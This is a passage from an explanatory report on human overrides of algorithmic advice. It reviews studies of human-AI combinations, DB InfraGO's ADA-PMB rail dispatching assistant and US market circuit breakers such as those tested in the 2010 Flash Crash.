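Evidence from public agencies is more favourable to human judgement. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an optimisation program, not a learning AI system, that assigned legal cases to analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts, and the program chose them for the other 56. Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year, and receiving cases from the program lowered the chance of finishing on time by about 5 percentage points. The evidence for this is moderate, because the estimate came close to statistical significance only after adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, and even then it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.07).

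The managers knew which analysts wrote well, understood an industry and were reliable under pressure. The program had none of this information, and the agency hadn't yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. Managers were much more likely to give complex cases to experienced staff, whereas the program spread them almost evenly. The program performed about as well as the managers on simple cases, and nearly all the loss came from complex ones.

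The same software was more useful as an adviser. Showing analysts a suggested completion date raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly when a manager had assigned the case. But the experiment may overstate the managers' performance, because each had fewer analysts to consider than usual. It also compared managers with a program they couldn't change, so it doesn't show how well they would have done if they had corrected the program's assignments.

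In child protection, the evidence suggests that people and an algorithm can each supply what the other lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of US social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, which a machine-learning model had calculated from past welfare records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

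The workers considered other information as well as the score. They knew what the caller had just alleged and could ask whether the family's circumstances had changed. They also seem to have considered whether an investigation would help, which is separate from how much danger a child is in. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to this kind of information, perhaps because they spent less time searching through a family's history.

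But the trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't. It didn't let the algorithm decide alone for any group of families, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score would have outperformed the algorithm alone, but this estimate relies on statistical modelling and is weaker evidence than the finding about injuries.

A study of college advising has a similar limit. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,269 meetings at Georgia State University between students and five advisers who also used an algorithm that flagged students at risk. It estimates that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the algorithm lacked, such as money troubles or career plans. The test behind this estimate checks whether an adviser's choices are linked to students' later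 results in a way the algorithm's data can't explain. Expert choices should pass, but so might choices that made no difference, and the paper proves that records of this kind can't distinguish the two.

### The average across experiments

It is easy to find cases where people improve on an algorithm and cases where they do worse, so the average across many studies is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Both report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

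| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second comparison matters more for overrides, because the alternative to an override is to let the plan stand. In the 2026 update, that comparison rests on only 171 effect sizes, and the authors checked just 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. Results also varied enormously between experiments in both reviews, so the average is a poor predictor of results in any particular control room.

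Relative skill explains part of the variation. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, overrides will do more harm on average as AI systems become better than people at more tasks, unless the people have information the system lacks.

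However, people can still be useful when AI is stronger. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered more questions correctly than the model did alone. On questions the model couldn't solve, people still scored higher with it than they did on their own.

The design of the experiments may also understate how well people can perform. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from feedback on their results. Humans and AI together performed somewhat better in studies with feedback, though the evidence was tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A signaller who never hears how an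 override affected the next junction also lacks this feedback.

### What predicts a good override

Good overrides usually depend on a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, but having such a fact isn't enough. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues works out how informative a change must be. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

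var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Adjustments add variance, var(η), so they reduce the total only if they offset enough of the algorithm's error, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 units of variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. The correlation between adjustments and the algorithm's errors must be below −0.5 when the two are typically the same size, but only below −0.125 when adjustments are a quarter as large. Small changes therefore require less accurate knowledge to be worthwhile, as in the two-site model.

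Large overrides can still help. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that when demand planners cut an algorithm's forecast, they usually improved it, especially when the cut was large. But it found little evidence that the planners were using relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they often reacted to irrelevant cues. An override can help even if the person making it has no local knowledge, for instance when the algorithm's forecasts are consistently too high.

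People have more opportunity to improve on an algorithm when data are sparse or unstable. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of stocking decisions at a car parts retailer. Managers were more likely to override the model for new parts and parts with volatile demand, and in those cases they improved on it. But they intervened far too often overall. In the product category studied, they overrode 48% of recommendations, and 38% of all decisions were overrides they probably shouldn't have made. They missed a useful override in only about 10% of decisions.

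The same study provides the best evidence on incentives. Some of the retailer's shops belonged to independent owners, who worried about cash and suspected that the model was meant to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for both kinds of shop, but 37% of their overrides for independent shops lowered its recommendation, compared with 7% for company-owned shops. These cuts made stocking decisions worse, because the parts would often have sold. The managers were responding to pressure from someone with a different goal, much like the biased division managers in Alonso and colleagues' model.

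Fear of blame can affect decisions too. Albright, an economist, found that when an algorithm recommended lenient treatment, bail judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases, perhaps because the recommendation protected them if something went wrong. Public scrutiny doesn't seem to correct this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. Greater accountability can change how often people override without improving their choices.

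Workload also affects how often people override algorithms. According to IESE Business School, most managers at the fashion chain Zara departed from a pricing tool more often when they had too many recommendations to check. Clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions later led those who overrode the tool most often to move closer to its advice. Control room staff also face too many decisions at once during a disruption, and it is harder to give them feedback on each one.

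### What happens beyond the decision

Most of these studies evaluate each decision separately. That works for bail, where releasing one defendant usually has little effect on what another does. It works less well for a shop, where customers may buy one pair of boots instead of another, and it would be seriously misleading on a railway. In the two-site example, a study that measured only site 1 would have counted the full switch as a success.

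Researchers who considered spillovers mostly tried to keep them from distorting the comparison. Huelden and colleagues grouped similar products together so that shoppers switching between them wouldn't affect the results. Kesavan and colleagues repeated their analysis without products whose sales depended on each other and still found a gain. These precautions make sense for measuring one decision, but they leave out spillovers, the effect that matters most to a central coordinator.

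Zalando's results offer slight evidence of that effect. When the company blocked all human discounts, prices across the whole range fell very slightly, even though they rose on the products managers had tried to discount. Huelden and colleagues believe that the pricing program was balancing the overall price level, so it responded to what happened on a small share of products by changing the prices of others. An override can therefore have effects elsewhere even if no customer or worker reacts to it.

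The Peruvian experiment comes closer to measuring effects on a whole system. If a manager gave an experienced analyst a difficult case and this delayed the analyst's other work, the results would include the delay. Studies of radiologists who reorder their work queues have a similar advantage, since moving one scan forward pushes others back. But the Peruvian managers were themselves coordinators who could see their whole team, so their success is better evidence that human knowledge helps in planning than that workers improve someone else's plan by changing one part of it.

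To measure spillovers from frontline overrides, researchers would have to compare whole networks or whole days. A railway could allow substitutions on some days, block them on others, and compare the total delay across all trains. It couldn't reasonably block refusals on safety grounds, so this kind of experiment couldn't measure the value of those overrides.

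## What happens when rail staff depart from the computed plan?

On a railway, changing the plan for one train can delay others many miles away, but it seldom causes a collision. The main reason is the interlocking, the safety equipment that links points and signals. It lets a signal clear only if the points are in the right position and no conflicting route is in use, and it makes the same checks whether a signaller, automatic route setting or a planning system requests the route. Hannah Richta is head of algorithms for operations at DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's rail network. She told Railway Gazette International that signalling centres keep hard-wired protection, so dispatchers and signallers can never authorise an unsafe movement.

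That protection covers only the dangers an interlocking can detect, which do not include passengers crowding a platform edge. It also covers less when equipment fails. A German driver who meets a faulty signal needs an order from the signaller to proceed, and the signaller must issue a separate one for each train. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Faktenblatt Digitaler Befehl* (2026), the network may need up to 500,000 of these orders a year. While trains run on such orders, safety depends more on the driver and signaller understanding each other, and a mistaken override could cause an accident.

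American railways also use positive train control, a system on board the locomotive that can stop a train if the driver makes certain mistakes. According to *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* (Cowen, Haaren and colleagues, 2026), it is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through wrongly set points. That list does not include sending the wrong train first through a junction. Neither this system nor an interlocking protects passengers from a decision that is safe but makes forty trains late.

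### Who decides what

In Germany, the signaller is responsible for safe train movements in a small, clearly bounded area. A dispatcher watches a longer corridor or larger network, decides the order of trains and coordinates the signallers there. The driver controls the train. Train companies also employ their own dispatchers, who look after crews, vehicles and passengers' connections.

How rail staff can override a plan depends on their job. A dispatcher can change the order of trains. A signaller can refuse the dispatcher's instruction or set another route, and a driver can stop or decline to move a train that seems unsafe. Some rail workers have a legal right to challenge an instruction they consider unsafe. Dispatchers are therefore the most likely to replace a computed plan with their own, and they do it from a control centre, where they cannot see the platform or the track.

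### How ADA-PMB produces its advice

DB InfraGO has been testing a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB since 2020, starting on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. The assistant advises dispatchers on everyday conflicts, such as two late trains that need the same track. Its recommendations come from mathematical optimisation, and machine learning only speeds up the search, although Railway Gazette International describes the assistant as AI-driven. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain how it works in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*.

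The program first builds a snapshot of the traffic from a detailed map of the tracks and signals, a list of closures, the timetable, the latest reported position of each train and the routes that signallers have already set. It then works out which routes each train could take and how fast it could run on them, allowing for the train to stop and restart at any main signal. In a small example in the paper, one stretch between two signals has ten possible speed profiles. Five trains with ten profiles each would give 100,000 combinations, not counting the different orders in which the trains could go.

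The program shortens the search by giving the solver hints about where a good solution is likely to be. Most of the traffic changes little from one minute to the next, so the program can often reuse parts of the last solution. For trains where it can't, a machine-learning model trained on past solutions predicts a speed profile. The solver can depart from these hints if it finds something better. According to slides by Richta (2025), the predictions improve performance by up to about 10%.

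The solver then looks for the plan with the least total delay at passenger and freight customers' stops in the area, taking into account which trains have priority. It considers all the trains together, because settling conflicts one pair at a time can create new ones further along. It usually looks about 20 minutes ahead and has 60 seconds to finish. DB InfraGO uses the result only if the solver can prove that it is close enough to the best possible plan. The usual measure of closeness is

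gap = (*D* − *L*)/*D*

where *D* is the total weighted delay in the best plan found so far, and *L* is a level that the solver has proved no plan can get below. The gap must be no more than 10%. If the best plan has 40 minutes of delay and the solver has proved that no plan can have less than 36, the gap is exactly 10% and the plan passes. If the solver has ruled out only plans with less than 34 minutes, the gap is 15% and the program discards the result, even though the plan may in fact be the best one.

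Finally, the program checks the plan against what happened on the tracks during the calculation and turns the plan into advice. The advice may be to let one train overtake another, change the order in which two trains join a line, move the place where trains pass each other on a single-track line, or switch a train to another track.

A dispatcher who rejects this advice may be choosing a better plan, even by the program's own measure. In the first example, a dispatcher might know of a solution with 37 minutes of delay, which would beat the 40-minute plan and still be consistent with the proof. More importantly, the proof covers only what is in the model. ADA-PMB does not consider cases in which two journeys need the same crew or vehicle, partly because it lacks the data. It could recommend holding a late train for five more minutes without counting the delay to another train that is waiting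 for the late train's driver.

The train company's dispatcher may well know about the driver. The Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), which the German transport ministry set up to make trains more reliable, describes a planned "negotiator" component that would take the companies' own proposals into account, a form of replanning. Deutsche Bahn, DB InfraGO's parent company, already does something similar with its delay forecasts. According to heise online's *Forecasting machine*, the automatic forecast can allow for known roadworks but "reaches its limits" when a points fault occurs as well. Dispatchers can then ask the driver and enter a better estimate by hand.

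DB InfraGO also had a legal reason to build the assistant around optimisation. It must treat competing train companies equally, and Zieger and Richta argue that it is hard to explain why a pure machine-learning system chose a solution, or to prove that the solution is the best one. The same duty makes dispatchers' overrides harder to defend. The taskforce reports that some train companies already find dispatchers' decisions opaque and distrust them. If a dispatcher goes against the computed advice and puts a Deutsche Bahn express ahead of a competitor's train, the competitor cannot easily tell whether the dispatcher had a good reason.

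### From the recommendation to the signal

In the pilot set-up that Zieger and Richta describe, the advice appears in a separate window beside the main control system. The dispatcher reads it, looks for the trains on the main screen and decides whether it makes sense. If it does, the dispatcher phones the signaller, who carries it out. Zieger and Richta say this procedure leaves some recommendations unused, especially under stress, when there are many conflicts at once. The British signallers in Balfe and colleagues' study averaged 28 seconds per phone call. At that rate, two calls take nearly as long as ADA-PMB needs to compute a new set of recommendations. Some departures from the plan may therefore happen because a dispatcher who agreed with the advice had no time to pass it on.

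The planned digital workflow would remove most of these calls. When a warning sign on the main screen marked a conflict, the dispatcher would click on the sign to see the recommendation, then accept or reject it. An accepted recommendation would go to the screen of the signaller, who could also accept or reject it. The two would need to talk only if they disagreed, and Zieger and Richta expect those conversations to be about local knowledge.

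This is advisory mode with two approvals, so either person can block a change. Blocking a change to the order of trains leaves the old order in place. In Zieger and Richta's example, a slower train is on time at a station and a faster one behind it is three minutes late. If the dispatcher rejects the recommended overtaking, or doesn't respond before the slower train leaves, the faster train stays behind it. Requiring two approvals can therefore stop good recommendations as well as bad ones.

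Some lines have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the route from Munich to Lindau, signallers have received ADA-PMB's advice directly since 2025. They decide whether to follow it, make the safety check and authorise the train to move. This lets the person with the best view of local conditions decide without a phone call, but no second person with a wider view checks the decision.

In November 2025, DB InfraGO planned to show the advice on dispatchers' main screens by December 2026, introduce the digital workflow from 2027 and have everything working by the end of 2027. In its March 2026 report, the taskforce allowed until early 2027 to connect the assistant to the main system, followed by a gradual rollout. In a roadmap presented in May 2026, DB InfraGO also expected benefits from 2027. Under these schedules, dispatchers and signallers would still be agreeing changes by telephone in December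 2026.

US freight railroads take a similar position on who has the final say. *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*, a briefing from the Association of American Railroads, describes software that suggests routes, puts trains in order and adjusts their timing. Dispatchers, who often manage hundreds of miles of track, "remain in control" of coordinating the trains. The association represents the employers, and its statement is about formal authority. It doesn't cover how long dispatchers have to question a suggestion or how managers treat those who reject many, which a dispatchers' union would probably want to know.

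Dispatchers can use their authority better if they can see what a decision will do elsewhere. Deutsche Bahn has a separate AI tool for dispatchers at its train companies. Richta and Deutsch (2024), in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, explain that it combines a simulation of the network with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The tool can show the effects of an action up to an hour ahead. In an example from Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, a school class boards slowly, and the delayed train reaches a single-track section at the same time as another train. The dispatcher can play the recommended solution forward like a video before deciding. Playing forward the alternative would be just as important for a dispatcher considering an override. Deutsche Bahn reports that the tool can make up delays of up to eight minutes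 in Stuttgart.

### What happened when trains ran in a different order

DB InfraGO has published one comparison between following ADA-PMB's advice and departing from it. It covers advice on which train should go first where lines merge around Frankfurt. According to Richta, staff followed the advice 7,183 times (about 70% of cases) and departed from it 3,048 times. Following it improved what the company calls a train's "relative position", a measure of how it runs against the timetable, by an average of 100 seconds. The effect varied widely by location. It was largest at Hanau West, and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau, where journeys through the area begin or end.

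The 70% is best read as a rate of agreement. Richta and Deutsch describe it as the share of cases in which trains ran as ADA-PMB suggested, and the pilot display had buttons for anonymous feedback but none for accepting a recommendation. The figure probably includes cases in which the dispatcher would have chosen the same order without advice. The other 30% may include both deliberate overrides and advice that nobody read in time.

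The 100 seconds would be strong evidence against overrides if the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, but they probably weren't. Zieger and Richta say themselves that staff are most likely to leave advice unused when conflicts are frequent, and trains lose more time in those conditions whatever anyone decides. Suppose that a train loses 60 seconds at a junction in quiet periods and 260 in busy ones, and that the order of trains makes no difference at all. If 20% of the followed recommendations and 70% of the others fell in busy periods, the average loss would be 100 seconds in the first group and 200 in the second. The advice would seem to save 100 seconds while doing nothing. (These numbers are invented, and the company's statistical estimate may have corrected for some of this.)

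Dispatchers' local knowledge could also distort the comparison. If they reject advice mainly when they know of a problem the program has missed, following the advice in those cases might have made the delay worse. The 100 seconds would then be a poor estimate of what the railway would gain if dispatchers always followed the advice.

The figure is also older and less certain than it appears in later documents. Richta and Deutsch reported the same 70% and 100 seconds in March 2024, so the result comes from the early part of the trials. The taskforce reports a gain of *up to* 100 seconds on local pilot lines, but Richta's slides give 100 seconds as the average.

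DB InfraGO could quite easily run a fairer test by hiding the recommendations on randomly chosen days. It could then compare the total delay of all trains, including those in neighbouring areas, on days with and without recommendations. Dispatchers would work as they always have on the days with recommendations, and the interlocking would protect trains every day. This would measure the value of the advice, but measuring the value of overrides would still require a trial that stopped dispatchers from substituting their own decisions on some days.

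Balfe and colleagues' study of British signallers doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't show whether their interventions made trains more punctual.

### When a good plan for one area delays the next

ADA-PMB cannot optimise the whole German network at once, because the calculation grows faster than the number of trains. DB InfraGO therefore divides the network into areas, each with its own copy of the program. The pilot areas that Zieger and Richta list each have between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Planners choose an area's size by how often the program can finish in time, typically aiming for at least 90% of peak calculations to come within the 10% gap. With one calculation a minute, up to six an hour could then fail to produce usable new advice, and dispatchers would have to manage without it.

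Zieger and Richta illustrate the problem at the boundaries with three trains. Two are travelling from area A into area B, where they have to get past a third coming the other way. In area A, the program resolves a conflict by letting one of the first two trains overtake the other. If the areas don't share their results, the program in area B still uses the trains' old order. Its plan has the third train wait a long time while the other two pass, so that train leaves the area much later than necessary.

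The remedy is to send the new order and arrival times from area A to area B, so that the program there can find a better place for the trains to pass. But information moves only in the direction the trains travel, so area A does not receive area B's results. Suppose the overtaking saves three minutes in area A but makes the third train five minutes later in area B, so that the total delay rises by two minutes. The program in area A will still recommend the overtaking, because it counts only delays at stops in its own area. The program makes the same mistake as the worker at site 1 in the two-site model, who switched fully to the best local action.

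Zieger and Richta acknowledge that linking areas in this way does not always produce the best plan for the whole network. The calculations in different areas also finish at different times, and the plans may take several rounds to settle. This reverses the usual argument about overrides near a boundary, because a dispatcher who can see both areas, or who has just spoken to a colleague in the next one, may have information about a wider area than the program uses. That dispatcher could reduce the total delay by rejecting the program's advice.

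Larger areas would make such cases less common. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) describes a system, tested only in simulation, in which a learned AI model controls every train at once. In scenarios with up to 41 trains around Magdeburg, it had a success rate of 94% and took less than 30 seconds. Its computing time grew only in proportion to the number of trains, while classical methods needed more than an hour for 35 trains. ADA-PMB avoids such long calculations by accepting slightly suboptimal plans and looking only a short way ahead. The learned system might need fewer boundaries, but staff would find it harder to see why it had chosen a plan, which would make it harder to judge when to reject one.

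### Regional dispatchers and a final decision-maker

Human dispatchers have the same problem with boundaries. DB InfraGO organises its dispatching by region, so a long-distance train passes from one team to another during its journey. The taskforce found that the best decisions for one region are sometimes poor for the network. Train companies also lose time because they must deal with several control centres, each looking only at its own part of the route. None of this involves AI, which DB InfraGO uses in dispatching only in pilots.

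The taskforce wants to put controllers in the national network control centre who are responsible for a train from start to destination, with the power to overrule regional centres in a conflict. One controller might oversee a freight train from the port of Hamburg to the Austrian border. This would move authority away from the people closest to the trains, though the taskforce also wants to strengthen dispatching at stations and along busy lines.

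It bases its case for central control on the judgement of people who know the industry, and gives no figures for how much delay regional decisions cause. One of the first steps it recommends is for DB InfraGO to find out how its existing corridor dispatching affects service quality. Trade union representatives sat on the taskforce, but the members settled their disagreements while drafting, so it is unclear whether any of the representatives objected to this shift of authority.

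The proposal itself also has a weakness. A controller who follows one freight train across the country sees the train's whole route, but has a reason to push it through at each junction and may not notice the local services it holds up. In the terms of Alonso and colleagues' model, a bias towards a train would replace the bias towards a region. The taskforce expects decisions that are best for the whole network, but to make them, controllers would need to see the effects on other trains and be accountable for them.

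The risk is greatest on the busiest parts of the network. The taskforce reports that punctuality falls clearly once traffic on a section exceeds 115% of its designed capacity, and it lists the areas around Frankfurt, Munich, Cologne, Hamburg, Mannheim, Hanover and Berlin as affected. Trains there run so close together that one late departure quickly delays others. A four-minute hold that would do no harm on a rural branch line could affect dozens of trains at Frankfurt.

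The taskforce prefers rules to on-the-spot decisions for recurring conflicts. Train companies would agree in advance which train waits for a late connection in a given situation, and signallers would apply the agreement. This treats every company the same and lets staff at the next junction know what to expect. But a fixed rule cannot take account of how many passengers are changing trains on a particular evening, which someone on the platform can see.

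For major disruptions, the taskforce proposes ready-made plans that everyone involved would carry out together. Each would set out where trains turn back early and which other platforms they can use, given the platforms' height and length. Signallers can contribute what they know while the plans are being drafted, without overriding anything. If a signaller points out at that stage that a platform is too short, the planners can choose another and work out the effects on other trains. Somebody would have only a few minutes to find another platform if the signaller had to refuse the plan during a disruption, with a long train already approaching.

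## Who should be able to stop a market?

A pause in trading is weaker than a red signal that stops every train on its track, because the same share usually trades in several places and the people who wanted to sell it still do. The LULD (Limit Up/Limit Down) Plan, a set of US rules against sudden price moves, has 14 exchanges among its members, and a share listed on one can usually trade on most of the others.

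Markets also have no central coordinator like the railway's, since no system computes one plan for all buyers and sellers. The closest equivalents are the exchanges' computers, which match orders by fixed rules, and trading firms' programs, which split large orders into small ones and send them to many venues. The programs central to the market breakdowns of 2010 and 2012 were conventional software, not AI. Circuit breakers, the preset rules that pause trading when prices move beyond a stated limit, are also conventional software.

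### Where the orders go

Suppose buyers on one exchange want 8,000 shares in a company, at prices spread evenly from $25.00 down to $24.80, and buyers on a second exchange want another 2,000 over the same range. An investor who sells 5,000 shares across both exchanges pushes the price down to about $24.90. If the first exchange pauses, 80% of the demand is removed, but the investor can still sell on the second exchange. The first 2,000 shares use up every buyer there down to $24.80, leaving 3,000 to sell at lower prices, perhaps to someone who left an offer to buy at $20.

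Products that track a whole index are linked in a similar way. An investor can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by trading the shares, a fund that holds them, or a futures contract in Chicago. Trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell whichever is more expensive, so a fall in one quickly spreads to the others. When trading in one pauses, a nervous investor can sell another. An exchange that halts trading on its own is therefore like the worker at site 1 in the two-site model, whose sensible local change causes a loss at site 2.

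### Two brakes on 6 May 2010

US share prices fell about 9% and then rebounded on 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They identified the trigger as a mutual fund company's program for selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

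At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computer automatically paused futures trading for five seconds because the waiting orders threatened to set off a chain of sales at much lower prices. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and then recovered. CME Group, which owns the exchange, produced a chart in which futures and shares fell almost in tandem until the pause, after which futures stopped falling and shares kept going down. CME Group believed that the pause had helped the recovery, but it was defending its own system, and one before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened otherwise. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee also thought that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short if major news broke.

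The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguard, which briefly suspended automatic trading in a share when its price moved too far too quickly, so that people on the floor could look for buyers. Other venues kept trading, and the rules let traders bypass an exchange whose quotes were no longer immediately available. Many buyers had withdrawn from those venues too. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

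Exchanges argued afterwards about whether New York's slow-downs had protected its shares or driven sellers to thinner markets. The slow-downs could have done both. The main difference from Chicago was that the futures contract traded on only one exchange, so anyone who wanted to sell it had to wait, while New York shares could be sold in many other places.

### One limit for every venue

US stock exchanges already had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it required a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading. In 2012 regulators approved a price band for each share and a new market-wide halt. Both apply on every US stock exchange at once, whether an order comes from a person or a program.

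| Rule | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies | 5% above or below the recent average price | 15 seconds to recover, then a pause of at least five minutes |
| Price band, most other shares | 10% above or below the recent average price | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | At least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | At least 15 minutes |
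| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The bands in the table are for shares priced above $3, and the band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. Levels 1 and 2 apply only until 3:25 p.m., and according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), each can halt the market only once a day.

Two central data services set a share's price band by averaging the price of its trades over the past five minutes and putting a floor and a ceiling around that average. For a large company averaging $25, the floor is $23.75 and the ceiling is $26.25, and exchanges must not trade outside them. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Unless all the shares on offer at that price are bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute trading pause everywhere,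 which it can extend by another five minutes.

Nobody on a trading desk can waive this rule. The listing exchange has some discretion in one case, when the highest bid is below the floor but sellers are asking more than the floor price. Trading can then dry up without reaching a limit state, and the exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

The band limits the speed of a fall more than its size, because the average moves with the price. If a share drops steadily by 5% over five minutes, its average is only about 2.5% above its latest price, so it stays inside a 5% band. At that rate it could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without a pause. The market-wide halt measures falls from the previous day's close, so a slow fall can also trigger it, but only if the whole index falls.

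Somebody also has to keep the limits up to date. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the market-wide halts permanent, describes how earlier limits became outdated. In 1988 the limits were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, equal to about 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but in October 1997 the market hit both in one day, at about 4.5% and 7%, and the industry thought neither fall had justified a halt. Regulators then set limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, the first of which was too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash. A preset stop still depends on human judgement, but people have to exercise it in the years before a crisis, by choosing the limit and noticing when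 it no longer makes sense.

### When the pauses got in the way

A severe test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. The S&P 500 never fell far enough to halt the whole market.

Many of the pauses were in funds that hold many different shares. A dealer prices such a fund by adding up the value of the shares in it. That morning, NYSE market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, were opening many shares by hand, and some opened well after 9:30. Dealers who couldn't see current prices for all the shares in a fund either offered very little for it or withdrew. Some large funds briefly traded more than 30% below their previous prices, and the bands paused some of them repeatedly.

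Each pause applied on every exchange, so the rules had dealt with the problem of 2010. But each pause covered only one share or fund, and a fund's price depended on the shares it held. The people opening shares by hand may have found better prices by taking longer, which would have helped investors in those shares but made the funds harder to price. A dispatcher faces the same conflict when holding a train helps its passengers but delays other trains.

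Reopening after a halt is still partly manual. NYSE's market makers can run the auction by hand if conditions require it, and it may then start after the 15 minutes are up. On two sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, software runs the auction within a set price range. If no price in that range works, the software widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

### Four halts in March 2020

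The market-wide halt in its present form was first used during the Covid-19 crash, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at level 1. On 16 March the index reached the limit one second after trading opened.

The halt worked as a way of stopping every venue together. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds in time and reopened them all within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. Exchange staff and regulators were on a conference call before each halt began, and the call stayed open until trading resumed. There were small lapses, as some futures traded for another minute and options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

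The futures market had a more serious mismatch. Its overnight limit was 5%, while the stock market's first limit was 7%. Fortune (2020) reported that futures hit their limit before the first halt, which distorted the prices traders use to judge where shares should open. In October 2020, ten years after the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange raised its overnight limit to 7%, matching the stock market's first limit.

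It is harder to say whether the halts calmed traders. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchange representatives and industry advisers, noted that price swings had settled down afterwards, and NYSE concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was no normal trading beforehand to compare with. Prices also usually swing most in the first part of the morning, so they would probably have settled somewhat without a halt. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

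MIT Sloan quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioning whether the market had to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A pause is most useful when prices have fallen for no good reason, because it gives buyers time to notice. In March 2020, investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A preset limit triggers a halt in either situation, and in the second one the halt keeps people from selling at a fair price.

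### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A published limit may also help cause the fall it is meant to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. An investor who needs to sell today sees the index down 6% and knows that trading will stop at 7%. Selling now avoids the risk of being unable to sell later, but it pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives the next investor more reason to hurry.

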